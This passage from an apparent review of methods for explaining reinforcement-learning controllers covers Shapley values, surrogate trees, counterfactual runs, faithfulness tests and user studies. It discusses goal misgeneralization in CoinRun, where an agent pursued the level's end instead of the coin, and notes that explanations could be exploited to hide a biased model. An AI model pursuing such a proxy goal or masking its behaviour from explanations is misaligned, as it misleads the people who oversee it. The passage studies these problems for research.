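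In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) compared marginal and causal scores on a real robot arm. In an earlier study of the same task, *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, Remman and Lekkas (2021) had questioned whether it was safe to treat correlated features as independent. The arm had to move a lever from one random angle to another. Its controller, a neural network trained in simulation, received eight numbers: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It returned movements for the shoulder, elbow and wrist, and a command to open or close the gripper.

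The researchers recorded 15 runs on the real arm and chose three moments to explain, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. The remaining 13 runs supplied values for the unknown features. For the causal scores, they also had to specify which features influence which. They put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the distances, and finally the lever's current angle.

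The two methods generally ranked the features differently, with marginal scores giving more weight to the distances and causal scores giving more to the joint angles that determine them. While the arm was pulling the lever, the two distances made up over half of the total marginal score for three of the four commands. As the arm grasped the lever, the lever's current angle had the highest marginal score but the lowest causal score overall. Remman and colleagues found the low causal score curious, since the arm can't be guided to grasp the lever without information about its position. They suspect that the causal method gave some of the angle's credit to features earlier in the order.

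The software also required them to specify influences they knew were wrong. The target angle is random and affects none of the other features, but it had to go somewhere in the order. The joint angles don't necessarily affect the gripper's opening, but the software had no way to leave that link out. Both methods gave the target angle similar scores, which suggests that its place in the order did little harm.

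Remman and colleagues conclude that causal scores can agree better with human intuition. This is evidence that the scores are plausible, not that they are faithful, and it comes from three moments in one controller's behaviour. The study does show that two sets of bars for the same command can rank the features differently only because the program filled in the unknown features differently.

Minimal sufficient sets involve a similar choice. Suppose the controller uses distance. If every combination of features counts, a bent elbow is not sufficient for an output of 10, because the combinations include a bent elbow with the gripper far away, which is impossible. If only reachable positions count, a bent elbow is sufficient, and so is a close gripper. One version of the method by Izza and colleagues accepts rules that exclude impossible combinations. For the docking ship, someone would have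 to write rules for which combinations of position, heading and speed can occur. If those rules wrongly excluded a possible state, a necessary test could look redundant.

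## Can attributions for single actions explain behaviour over time?

A Shapley value or a minimal sufficient set describes one command in one state. A docking run is a long series of commands, each of which changes the states that follow. The operator may care more about whether the ship will reach its berth than about why the thrusters reversed. Different inputs can matter for the command, the result and a forecast of the result.

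### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separated these questions, and in 2025 Beechey and colleagues extended the work into a framework that explains behaviour, outcomes and predictions. All three explanations use the ordinary Shapley formula. They differ in v(C), the quantity when only the features in C are known:

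$$\begin{aligned}
\text{behaviour:}\quad & v(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]\\
\text{outcome:}\quad & v(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr]\\
\text{prediction:}\quad & v(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

In the behaviour formula, π(S, a) is the probability that the controller takes action a in state S. For a continuous command such as a thruster force, the average command replaces this probability. In the prediction formula, V̂ is the controller's or an observer's estimate of the return. Both formulas average over the states the controller visits that share the known values.

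The outcome formula uses the return that the controller later receives. Here μ_C is a modified controller that acts on the known features alone whenever it is in state s, and acts as usual everywhere else. An outcome score therefore shows how much the return depends on seeing a feature in that one state.

A grid of four squares shows why the distinction matters. The squares form two rows, with the goal just north of the upper row. The controller always moves north, which is the best move from every square. Each move subtracts 1 from the return and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper.

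Suppose the controller is in the lower row. If neither coordinate is known, the predicted return is 8.5, the average over the four squares. Learning the row lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not the column is known, so the row scores −0.5 and the column scores 0. But the controller would go north even if it didn't know its row, and it would still earn 8, so the outcome score is zero for both coordinates.

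The score of −0.5 correctly describes a predictor, since the row indicates how far away the goal is, but it doesn't describe the controller's performance, because the calculation doesn't account for how the controller might act differently without that information. Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier papers applied SHAP to estimated returns to try to explain reinforcement learning.

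Prediction scores can also miss a feature that matters. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the predicted return is zero in every state and every square gets a prediction score of zero. In one position where the opponent has two marks in a line and the player must block, the outcome scores are highest for those two marks, because a player who could not see them might lose.

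The two kinds of score can have opposite signs. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the secret code has two letters, each A or B. The player guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct, which leaves AB and BA. This clue gets a positive outcome score because it helps the player choose the next guess, but a negative prediction score because the other possible clue, no correct letters, would have left only BB.

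Outcome scores are the closest of the three to what an operator wants to know, but like all Shapley values, they average over situations in which the controller has less information than it really does. In a grid with five squares, the row number gets an outcome score of about −0.17 in one square because a controller given only its row would be more likely to bump into a wall. It gets this score even though the real controller also receives its column, and the row then makes no difference.

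Outcome scores also measure the effect of losing a feature in only one state. If the docking ship could not see the obstacle for one of its 2,500 steps, it would usually correct its course at the next, so the return would barely change. Nearly every feature could therefore have a tiny outcome score at every step, even if losing it for a whole minute would make the ship crash.

The bars are difficult to interpret, even for experts. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues explained why a taxi's vertical position contributed more to its performance than its horizontal position. In 2025, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two and that their explanation had considered only some of the feature combinations.

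### From single steps to whole runs

Averaging each feature's behaviour scores over the steps of a run does not usefully summarise the run. Beechey and colleagues prove that the average over the states a controller visits is zero for every feature, and the same holds for prediction scores.

In the earlier braking controller, for example, the four combinations of distance and closing speed are equally common. The Shapley value of distance is 30 for near and fast, 10 for near and slow, −30 for far and fast, and −10 for far and slow. These values add up to zero because each is measured relative to the average force. The average of their absolute values is 20, which shows how much the value varies but not when or in which direction.

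Another option is to hide a feature in every state instead of just one. In the five-square grid, this gives scores of 1.43 for the column and 0.64 for the row, averaged over the states the controller visits. These scores come closer to measuring a feature's role in a whole run. However, a controller that lacks a feature throughout may reach states that the original never visited. The formula may then have nothing to average, because no visited state shares the known values.

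Exact calculation is feasible only for small problems, because every set of features requires an average over all states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the scores. One network learns to predict the controller's action probabilities when some features are replaced by a value that marks them as hidden. States that differ only in the hidden features become identical inputs, so the network learns the average of their action probabilities, which is v(C). Another network learns to output the Shapley values directly. For outcomes, a further network estimates the return for every combination of state and hidden features, which avoids solving each combination separately.

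The method, called FastSVERL, was tested on a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, which is small enough to calculate the exact values. Its mean squared error fell below 0.01, which means a typical error below 0.1. On versions with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training for behaviour scores settled after roughly a million updates per network. This doesn't show that the scores are right, because nobody can calculate the exact values at that size.

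Replacing the first network with single randomly chosen states roughly halved the training time and improved accuracy. The experiments cover only discrete actions, while the docking ship's actions are continuous. Its states are continuous too, and Beechey and Şimşek warn that in large continuous state spaces, recorded runs give only a sparse picture of the states a controller visits.

### States that the controller avoids

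A controller's own actions determine which states appear in the plots, a more basic problem that faster computation does not solve. In an invented example, a ferry crosses a bay past a rock. Its controller follows a wide route that depends only on the ferry's position, and reverses the thrusters with a force of 80 kilonewtons whenever an obstacle is closer than 30 metres.

On ordinary crossings the ferry never comes that close, so the reversing force is zero in every recorded state, and obstacle distance has a behaviour score of zero at every step. Drawing the unknown features independently does not help, because the program draws them from the same crossings. Splitting on obstacle distance would not improve a surrogate tree's fit to these records. An operator could look through a thousand plots and conclude that the controller does not respond to obstacles, although it would respond to a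 close one with full force.

Now suppose the ferry is within 30 metres of an obstacle in 1% of recorded states. If the program draws unknown features independently, distance scores −0.8 in open water and 79.2 near an obstacle. If a clumsier controller with the same reversing rule gets that close in 20% of states, the open-water score is −16, which is 20 times larger in magnitude only because the ferry is near obstacles more often. A difference between two controllers' bars can therefore reflect where they go rather than how they respond.

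The published grid examples show the same dependence on a small scale. In the five-square grid, the column alone identifies the starting square on the left, but only because the controller never visits the other square in that column. The column would get a different score for a controller that visited both squares, even if that controller made the same move from the starting square.

### Two goals, one set of runs

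Ordinary runs also cannot distinguish between two goals that recommend the same action in every state the controller visits. Two controllers, one for each goal, would produce identical runs from the same starting states. Their behaviour scores would also be identical, because those scores depend only on the visited states and the actions taken there, so more plots of the same kind would not help distinguish the goals.

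The coin game described earlier is the standard example. In training, the coin always lay beside the end wall, so getting the coin and going right required the same moves until Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

They also examined the part of the agent that estimates the return during training, which is separate from the part that chooses actions. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. A map of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

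The agent did not seem to be heading for the wall, although that map might suggest it was. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The map explained the agent's estimated return, which was a poor guide to its behaviour. The estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it would have stopped or turned back.

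*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original finding and showed that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. This suggests that the coin's position has to vary during training, but not over the full range the agent will meet later.

*CoinRun* (2023) shows that a success rate can be misleading about an agent's goal. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done better because it avoided monsters and lava more often, not because it was looking for coins. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

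Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help improved performance, but when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, in which case it could not indicate that the coin had moved.

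An attribution method could have revealed this without moving the coin if it erased the coin from the image and checked whether the agent's action changed. But images without a coin do not occur in ordinary training runs, so this would also be an experiment outside those runs.

### Adding the next steps to a decision path

People often mention the future when they explain an action. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Madumal et al., 2020) reports on 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II. After actions and features, the most common element was timing, especially what the agent would do later. For instance, a player builds barracks to be able to train soldiers later. The paper's method adds this later action, called "distal", to a path through a surrogate tree.

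The method first fits a tree to states and actions recorded during training, with no more leaves than actions. It also needs a causal graph that shows which actions affect which features, and which features lead to reward. To explain an action, the program finds the state's path through the tree and the action's chain through the graph. It keeps only the features that appear on both, then adds the rewards at the end of the chain. A recurrent neural network predicts the later action from a sequence of past states and actions. The program includes the predicted action only if it is on the same causal chain.

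In one example, the agent builds a supply depot. The path through the tree tests the number of allied units (4) and barracks (1). The graph removes the barracks, leaving the explanation that the agent has four units and its goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. In another example, someone asks why the agent trained a marine instead of building barracks. The explanation is that it has fewer units than the optimal 18 and training a marine will enable it to attack.

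These explanations depend on how well the tree matches the agent. The small trees predicted 97% of actions in StarCraft II, 73% in LunarLander and 68% for a simulated walking robot. Letting the trees grow without a limit changed accuracy little in most tasks but reduced it to 86% in StarCraft II. These percentages don't measure how often the recurrent network predicts the right later action.

The causal graph is a more serious weakness when the aim is to find faults. It describes how the game works, not how the agent chooses, so it can exclude a feature that the agent wrongly relies on. It also supplies the goal used in the explanations. For the agent that runs past coins, a graph of the game's rules would end at the coin, because only the coin earns a reward, and every explanation would then give the coin as the agent's goal. The method helped people predict agents' actions in a user study,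 but it assumes that the agent has learned the goal its designers rewarded.

### Runs that would not otherwise happen

Counterfactual trajectories show what a controller does after something has changed. For example, the step-by-step test in *Know your Trajectory* forces a different action at one moment, then lets the controller continue. This shows the consequences of a different choice, but only from states on a recorded run.

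*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for testing a controller further from its usual route. A program runs the controller and pauses it at a random moment. A second controller, built to explore, then takes over for a fixed number of steps and moves to a less familiar state. The original controller resumes, and viewers watch what it does from there. For the ferry, the explorer could steer towards the rock and hand back control 25 metres from it, which would reveal the reversing rule at once.

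The program steers the controller to unusual states instead of placing it in them directly, because many such states are impossible and steering guarantees that a state is reachable. The method assumes that the new situations people care about are reachable in the training environment, and that the environment responds to actions in nearly the same way as before. Someone also has to decide which states to aim for. Without better information, Frost and colleagues aim for all reachable states equally.

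The experiments used a small grid of rooms, where the researchers could program a perfect explorer by hand. In a user study, the videos helped participants with one of two tasks. Exploring a ship's states evenly would be much harder, and most of the runs might start from situations that would never occur in a harbour.

*Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (2023) changes the controller instead. It looks for one that stays close to the original but has gained or lost some skill, and compares the two. The method assumes that the controller chooses actions with some randomness, so it does not directly fit one that always gives the same command in the same state. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) uses counterfactual trajectories to explain a reward function learned from data, so it is useful only where such a function exists.

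*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found few counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning, and those closely followed techniques for single predictions, without allowing for the added complexity of reinforcement learning. Saulières, whose survey covers papers up to 2024, still describes counterfactual methods as under-represented.

Even good exploration would not have exposed the problem in the coin game, because no sequence of moves can shift the coin from the right-hand end. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unlikely to help when the new situation is unreachable in training. Langosco and colleagues had to edit the levels, which required them to think of moving the coin. A comparable test for the docking ship would need a simulated harbour where the berth is not beside the familiar quay.

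## How can one test whether a plot is faithful to the controller?

If a plot gives obstacle distance the longest bar, anyone who can run the controller can change that distance and see whether the command changes. Most faithfulness tests build on this idea. They change the inputs, scramble the network's weights or alter the simulated world. Any of these tests can pass an unfaithful plot or fail a faithful one.

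### Deleting the top features

In a deletion test, a researcher replaces the highest-ranked features with neutral values, runs the controller again and measures how much its output changes. If it barely changes, the ranking looks wrong. A companion test keeps the top features and replaces all the others, which should leave the output as it was. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the change in the deletion test "comprehensiveness" and the change in the companion test "sufficiency". (This sufficiency is weaker than the guarantee behind a minimal sufficient set, because the test tries only some of the possible values.)

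The two tests can contradict each other. Suppose a machine has two alarms, both on and equally important, and a plot happens to list the first one on top.

| The controller stops the machine if | Switch off the top alarm | Keep only the top alarm on |
|---|---|---|
| either alarm is on | still stops, so the plot fails | still stops, so the plot passes |
| both alarms are on | keeps running, so the plot passes | keeps running, so the plot fails |

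A third measure, infidelity, compares the change in output predicted from the scores with the actual change. If each alarm scores 0.5 for the "either" controller, the output should drop by 0.5 when one alarm is switched off, but it stays the same. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats the conflict among these measures as an open problem. Checking that the scores add up to the output doesn't resolve the conflict, because Shapley values pass that check automatically.

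*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes deletion tests in a benchmark for explaining reinforcement learning. It has controllers for six games, including a commercial basketball game with 520 state features and 52 actions. Two of its measures replace features with a reference value such as zero and check whether the controller's output stays the same. Two others disturb the features and measure the change in output. A fifth checks whether the explanation's scores stay similar when the input changes slightly, but a plot that never changed would get a perfect result on this measure.

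Zero is rarely a neutral value for a controller. In cart-pole, deleting the pole's angle by setting it to zero gives the controller the reading for a perfectly upright pole. For the docking ship, setting the berth's position to zero while leaving the obstacle distance at 200 metres produces an impossible state, a ship at its berth with no quay nearby. A large change in the command may then be only a response to the strange state.

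The collision flag is an extreme case because a collision ends the run. The flag is therefore zero in every state where the network has to act, and training probably never adjusted the weights attached to it. A test that set the flag to 1 would mostly measure their random initial values.

SHAP and LIME also run the model on unrealistic mixtures of values, so a deletion test that fills in features the same way can repeat their errors. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that someone could exploit this to hide a biased model behind harmless-looking explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires, as part of its definition of faithfulness, that the scores predict the effects of changes the model was trained to handle. A ship's network trained with randomly hidden sensors could meet this condition, but it would be a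 different network from the one already in service.

### How much the replacement value matters

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested saliency maps, which colour each part of a screen by its effect on the network's output. The methods they studied make these maps by covering or blurring parts of the screen and measuring how the output changes. Because a deletion test works in much the same way, they ran the test in reverse. They started with the whole screen covered, uncovered 84 pixels at a time in the map's order of importance, and recorded how quickly the network's output for its original action recovered.

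These are average scores for one method, Occlusion Sensitivity, over 1,000 states of Pac-Man. Higher is better, and the output is the estimated return.

| Map | Test starts from a black screen | Test starts from random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Made by covering patches in black | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Made by covering patches in grey | close to a random map | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The black-patch map was far better than a random map in one test and worse in the other. Without the random map for comparison, it would be hard to tell that 0.54 was a poor score.

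Huber and colleagues also measured the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the state's overall value. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, when the test started from noise, random maps scored slightly higher than every method in the main comparison. The gaps were tiny compared with the variation between states, which suggests the methods did no better than chance. Changing how two of the methods covered the screen raised their scores above those of the random maps in this test, but with that change they did about as badly as random maps when the test started from black.

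The best method for the estimated return was not the best for the advantage. The game's displayed score, for instance, is a good clue to how well the game is going but usually not to which way to move. A map can therefore correctly show why the network estimates a high return without showing why it chose one action over another.

### Scrambling the network

If a plot stays the same after someone randomises the network's weights, it cannot reflect what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check for image classifiers in 2018 and found that some kinds of saliency map barely depended on the weights. Huber and colleagues applied it to their Atari controllers by randomising the network one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, and comparing each new map with the original.

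Most of the maps changed substantially. The main exception was Noise Sensitivity, which blurs a patch of the screen and sums the squared changes in the outputs for all actions. Its maps changed little when Huber and colleagues scrambled the output layer, although that layer most directly affects the choice of action. This is probably because a blur that strongly disturbs the network's internal activity will change some of the outputs, whatever the output layer's weights are. When the researchers counted only the output for the chosen action, the maps depended much more on that layer.

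The check can also raise false alarms. By one of three measures of similarity, LIME's maps hardly changed. Huber and colleagues think this is because LIME divides a given screen into the same patches every time, and that measure picks up the edges of the patches.

Passing the check shows only that the plot depends on the weights in some way. A plot that listed the features in reverse order of importance would change just as much as a correct one when the weights changed. Huber and colleagues therefore use the check to find methods that do not work at all, not to rank the others.

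A surrogate tree would pass almost automatically, because scrambling the network changes the actions that the tree learns from. Checking which parts of the tree stayed the same would still be useful. In the docking ship's tree, for example, tests on position might stay near the root because of the order in which the program tries splits.

### Changing the simulated world

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, first looked at how researchers used saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers, and only three of those claims had further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test. For example, one paper reported that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that to be false.

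Atrey and colleagues turned interpretations of saliency maps into predictions. Each prediction stated which object stood out on the map, what the agent had supposedly learned about it and what behaviour should result. They tested three of these predictions using ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state. Moving an object and letting the game redraw the screen produces a picture that the game could actually show, unlike blurring part of the screen.

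In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The map highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, which seemed to support a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the highlight weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

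In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the score display in four ways, including freezing it and replacing it with random numbers. The agent did worse to varying degrees, usually because it died earlier, so it did rely on the display. But changes in the map correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27), so although the map correctly identified this odd dependence, it was a poor guide to how strong the dependence was.

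The third prediction was that enemies in Amidar would stand out more as they came closer. In ordinary play, the correlations between distance and prominence were weak and differed in sign between enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, all five correlations were within 0.07 of zero.

The tests on tunnels and enemies show that people misread the maps, but the maps may still have been correct. Atrey and colleagues measured whether the highlight changed but didn't measure whether the agent's action changed. If the agent had memorised where its usual tunnel appears, even a perfectly faithful map might have changed when the tunnel moved.

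They advised using saliency maps to explore an agent's behaviour and looking for other evidence before explaining it, which still seems right. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes earlier uses of these maps as mainly exploratory, and tries to make them more systematic.

A decision path is easier to test in this way than a saliency map, because its features already have names and thresholds. However, it is difficult to change only one thing at a time. Moving the quay 50 metres further from the ship also moves the berth, so a new command could be a response to either. Placing a moored boat in open water would be a cleaner test of how the controller responds to obstacles. Atrey and colleagues add that repeated changes would not work well for controllers with memory.

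In small discrete problems, a program can check the possible changes exactly. *STACHE* (2025) finds the whole connected region of states around the current one in which the controller's action stays the same. It queries the controller itself, so it needs no surrogate. The ship's features are continuous, so applying this method would require rounding them first, and the result would depend on the rounding.

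### Testing explanations automatically

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that automates tests of this kind. They trained three controllers for Crafter, an open-world game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. For each explanation of a controller's behaviour, a language model writes five predictions, each consisting of a change to the game state and the action the controller should then take. A program makes each change, runs the controller and counts the correct predictions, so the language model doesn't judge its own predictions.

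A language model that wrote explanations from the results of SHAP and other tools scored 0.99 for fluency but only 0.17 for faithfulness. When Kim and colleagues had the model test its claims by changing the game state and running the controller, and drop the claims that failed, faithfulness rose to 0.46. The best of the other methods, a dashboard of tool results, scored 0.20.

This method had an advantage because it checks its claims in much the same way as the benchmark scores them, but more than half of the predictions were still wrong. The score covers only what an explanation predicts, so the tests may be easier for an explanation that makes a few simple claims than for one that describes a whole strategy.

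Kim and colleagues also point out that, on familiar data sets, a language model can predict a classifier's output just by knowing the right answer to the task. Similarly, anyone can guess that a docking ship will slow down near the quay, so predicting that correctly is little evidence that a plot is faithful. Better tests use situations where the controller might not do the obvious thing.

### Controllers with a known rule

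A researcher can plant a dependence in a controller instead of having to work out what the controller depends on. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that received an extra hint in its input. The agent played well, and saliency maps showed that it was relying on the hint.

Kim and colleagues used rewards to instill preferences in controllers: one earned more for achievements involving diamonds, one earned more for carrying more items, and one lost points for attacking monsters. But a reward does not guarantee that a controller's behaviour will depend on the intended feature, as the coin game showed. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring explanations against what the controller does rather than what its rewards were meant to teach it.

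Testing the plot on a controller with a hand-written rule is safer, because the researcher knows how each decision is made. Suppose the controller reverses the thrusters whenever an obstacle is within 30 metres, and in the recorded states the ship moves below 1 metre per second exactly when an obstacle is that close. A tree that splits on speed would fit the records perfectly, but the researcher would know that its path is wrong. The researcher could then add some fast approaches to the records to see how varied the data must be before the tree splits on distance.

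The planted rule also has to be hard enough to find. A good plot should give the collision flag no credit, but the flag is always zero in recorded states, so even a poor scoring method would usually pass this test. A single strong hint is much easier to detect than the many weak dependences that a trained network may have, so success with the hint is limited evidence that the method works on the network.

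### Agreement between methods

Nobody knows the true dependence for the docking ship, but different methods can be compared on the same commands. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas, 2021) applied LIME, linear model trees and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. It compared the methods' properties and suitability, and considered the explanations alongside important attributes of the docking agent. *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees* (2020), a master's thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, fitted trees to a path-following controller and found that the trees' scores "appear comparable" to SHAP's.

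This kind of agreement is encouraging, but it can arise for reasons unrelated to the network. Suppose a leaf holds the formula "4 times the heading error, plus 2 times the sideways offset", and both features average zero and vary independently. With a heading error of 5 and an offset of 3, the products behind the leaf's scores are 4 × 5 = 20 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the formula's Shapley values are also 20 and 6. They would agree even if the formula matched the network poorly.

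Applying SHAP to the network itself avoids this problem, but both methods can still miss behaviour that doesn't occur in the data they use. On ordinary crossings, the ferry described earlier never comes close enough to an obstacle to reverse its thrusters. A tree and SHAP scores based only on those crossings would both wrongly indicate that obstacle distance doesn't matter.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks in a way that controls how much explanation methods disagree about them. High agreement between two explanations may therefore reflect the training, and it does not show that either one is right.

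In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed had met conflicting explanations in their daily work. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, marginal and causal Shapley values can differ while each is correct under its own definition. A researcher can still use the disagreement to choose what to test next. If SHAP ranks speed first and the tree's scores rank distance first, the researcher can change each in the simulator and see which has the larger effect on the command.

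### Testing a path plot

A path plot can fail even if the tree matches the network and the scores describe the tree correctly, because the two may produce the same command for different reasons. In an invented example, the tree tests whether an obstacle is closer than 30 metres and whether the ship is moving faster than 1 metre per second. Both are true, and it sets a thruster's force to −40 kilonewtons. A researcher changes one feature at a time in the simulator and runs both the tree and the network:

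| State | Tree (kN) | Network (kN) |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded: obstacle at 28 m, speed 1.2 m/s | −40 | −42 |
| Obstacle at 35 m, same speed | 10 | −41 |
| Speed 0.8 m/s, same obstacle | 5 | 3 |

In the recorded state, the tree and the network differ by only 2 kilonewtons. This comparison has to cover the state that the plot explains, not just the average over whole runs. The first docking tree that Gjærum and colleagues built usually made its largest errors early in a run, far from the harbour.

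One can check the scores against the tree's commands. Changing either feature changes the tree's command by at least 45 kilonewtons, so a plot meant to show what this command depends on should include both. A program can extend this check to every branch of the tree.

The network's commands show whether the explanation also holds for the original controller. Slowing the ship changes the network's command by 45 kilonewtons, but moving the obstacle changes it by only 1 kilonewton. The first test on the path is therefore misleading as an explanation of the network in this state, although it describes the tree correctly.

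The same distinction matters for TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues introduced with their benchmark. It fits a group of trees to the controller's recorded actions and calculates Shapley values for those trees. Changing the trees' inputs would test only whether the scores describe the trees. To test whether they describe the controller, a researcher has to change the controller's inputs.

The test should cover more than one state, including unusual situations near the quay. The researcher should write down the predictions before running the network and compare the plot's ranking with a random one. For a continuous command, they should also decide in advance how large a change counts as a response. In this example, the network counted as ignoring the obstacle with a threshold of 5 kilonewtons, but as responding to it with a threshold of 0.5 kilonewtons.

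## Do the plots help people predict and judge an agent?

A plot can describe a controller correctly without helping readers predict what the controller will do. Only an experiment with people can show whether it helps, and such experiments are fairly rare. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study. Most of the experiments use games, where researchers can train several agents and know what each was rewarded for.

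### What the experiments measure

In the most common task, people see a situation, with or without an explanation, and predict what the agent will do next. Their scores are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people can often guess correctly. In one StarCraft II experiment described below, people who received no explanation still predicted 62% of an agent's actions.

If people read a surrogate tree and researchers mark their predictions against that tree rather than the controller's actions, the score measures only whether they can follow the tree's branches. Someone who read the LunarLander tree for the DQN controller perfectly would still mispredict the controller's action in 22% of states.

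In another task, people choose the better of two agents, for example by saying which one should play on their behalf. This measures trust through a decision instead of a rating. Trust is useful only if it matches what the agent can do, so a plot that makes people trust a bad agent has failed, even though the result would look like a success on a rating scale.

Developers mostly want to use the plots to find faults, but few experiments directly test whether the plots help with this. As the closest substitute, researchers train an agent on an odd reward and see whether people notice.

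Response time is hard to interpret because people can answer quickly either when a plot is clear or when they read it carelessly. Towers and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation and compared response times for right and wrong answers within each. They found a difference for only one kind, where right answers took longer. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if response time were unrelated to correctness) was 0.029. With four comparisons, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about one time in nine.

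Finally, most studies ask people to rate their satisfaction, understanding or trust, usually from 1 to 5.

### Reading a tree

Qian and colleagues tested the plot closest to a decision path. They gave 50 people four Ms. Pac-Man states and a surrogate tree, and asked which action the tree would choose. They recorded the answers and response times, then asked each person for one overall rating of their trust in the tree.

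Everyone used the same tree, and there was no comparison group. The paper presents the results only as charts of answers, times and trust ratings. Even a perfect score would not show that people can predict the original network. The methods section also describes a task in which people watch clips of the network and the surrogate and rate their trust in each, but the reported experiment includes only the rating of the tree.

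The questions do not fit the published tree either. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, some above 20,000, whereas the published tree first tests whether feature 13 is above 0.81. The participants probably worked from a different tree, perhaps an earlier version.

### Predicting what happens next

The experiment in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* is more informative because it includes a condition without explanations. Ninety people recruited online watched agents in three StarCraft II scenarios, in which the agent attacks an enemy base, rescues a missing unit, or builds a series of structures with a human player.

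Each person saw one scenario without explanations, one with causal explanations drawn from a graph of the game, and one with distal explanations, which add a surrogate-tree path and a forecast of a later action. After each scenario, people answered four questions by choosing one of three actions or "I don't know". These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
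|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 38 | 50 or 53 | 60 |
| Rescue | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Building together | 46 | 50 | 81 |

(The paper gives two different figures for causal explanations in the attack scenario.)

People did better with distal explanations than with none in all three scenarios. The advantage over causal explanations was statistically significant only in the building scenario. Unlike in the other two, people there had to say what they themselves should do next to help the agent. Knowing what an agent will do later probably makes it easier to help.

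This experiment is the best evidence that an explanation containing a tree path can help people predict an agent. But the distal explanations added both the path and the forecast, so we can't tell how much the path contributed. Participants read the explanations as sentences and never saw the path drawn.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied teams of robots in which each robot has its own controller and sees only its immediate surroundings. In their first experiment, 20 people answered questions about a team, such as whether one task must always come before another. They got an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions right when they had a summary of which robots do which tasks and in what order, compared with 3.1 when they had a separate graph of each robot's task sequences.

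In the second experiment, 21 people read short explanations of when robots do a task, why they fail to do it, or what they do afterwards. The new explanations distinguished conditions that must hold from conditions that may matter, because the order of some tasks is uncertain when robots act independently. The alternative explanations listed only the conditions that must hold. People predicted the robots' behaviour much better with the new explanations, and the average gain was more than twice the standard deviation for each type of question.

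Effects that large are unusual, and the choice of baseline may explain part of them. For the baseline, Boggess and colleagues adapted single-agent methods and applied them to each robot separately. People therefore had to work out how the robots cooperated, and many of the questions depended on this. Neither experiment had a condition without explanations.

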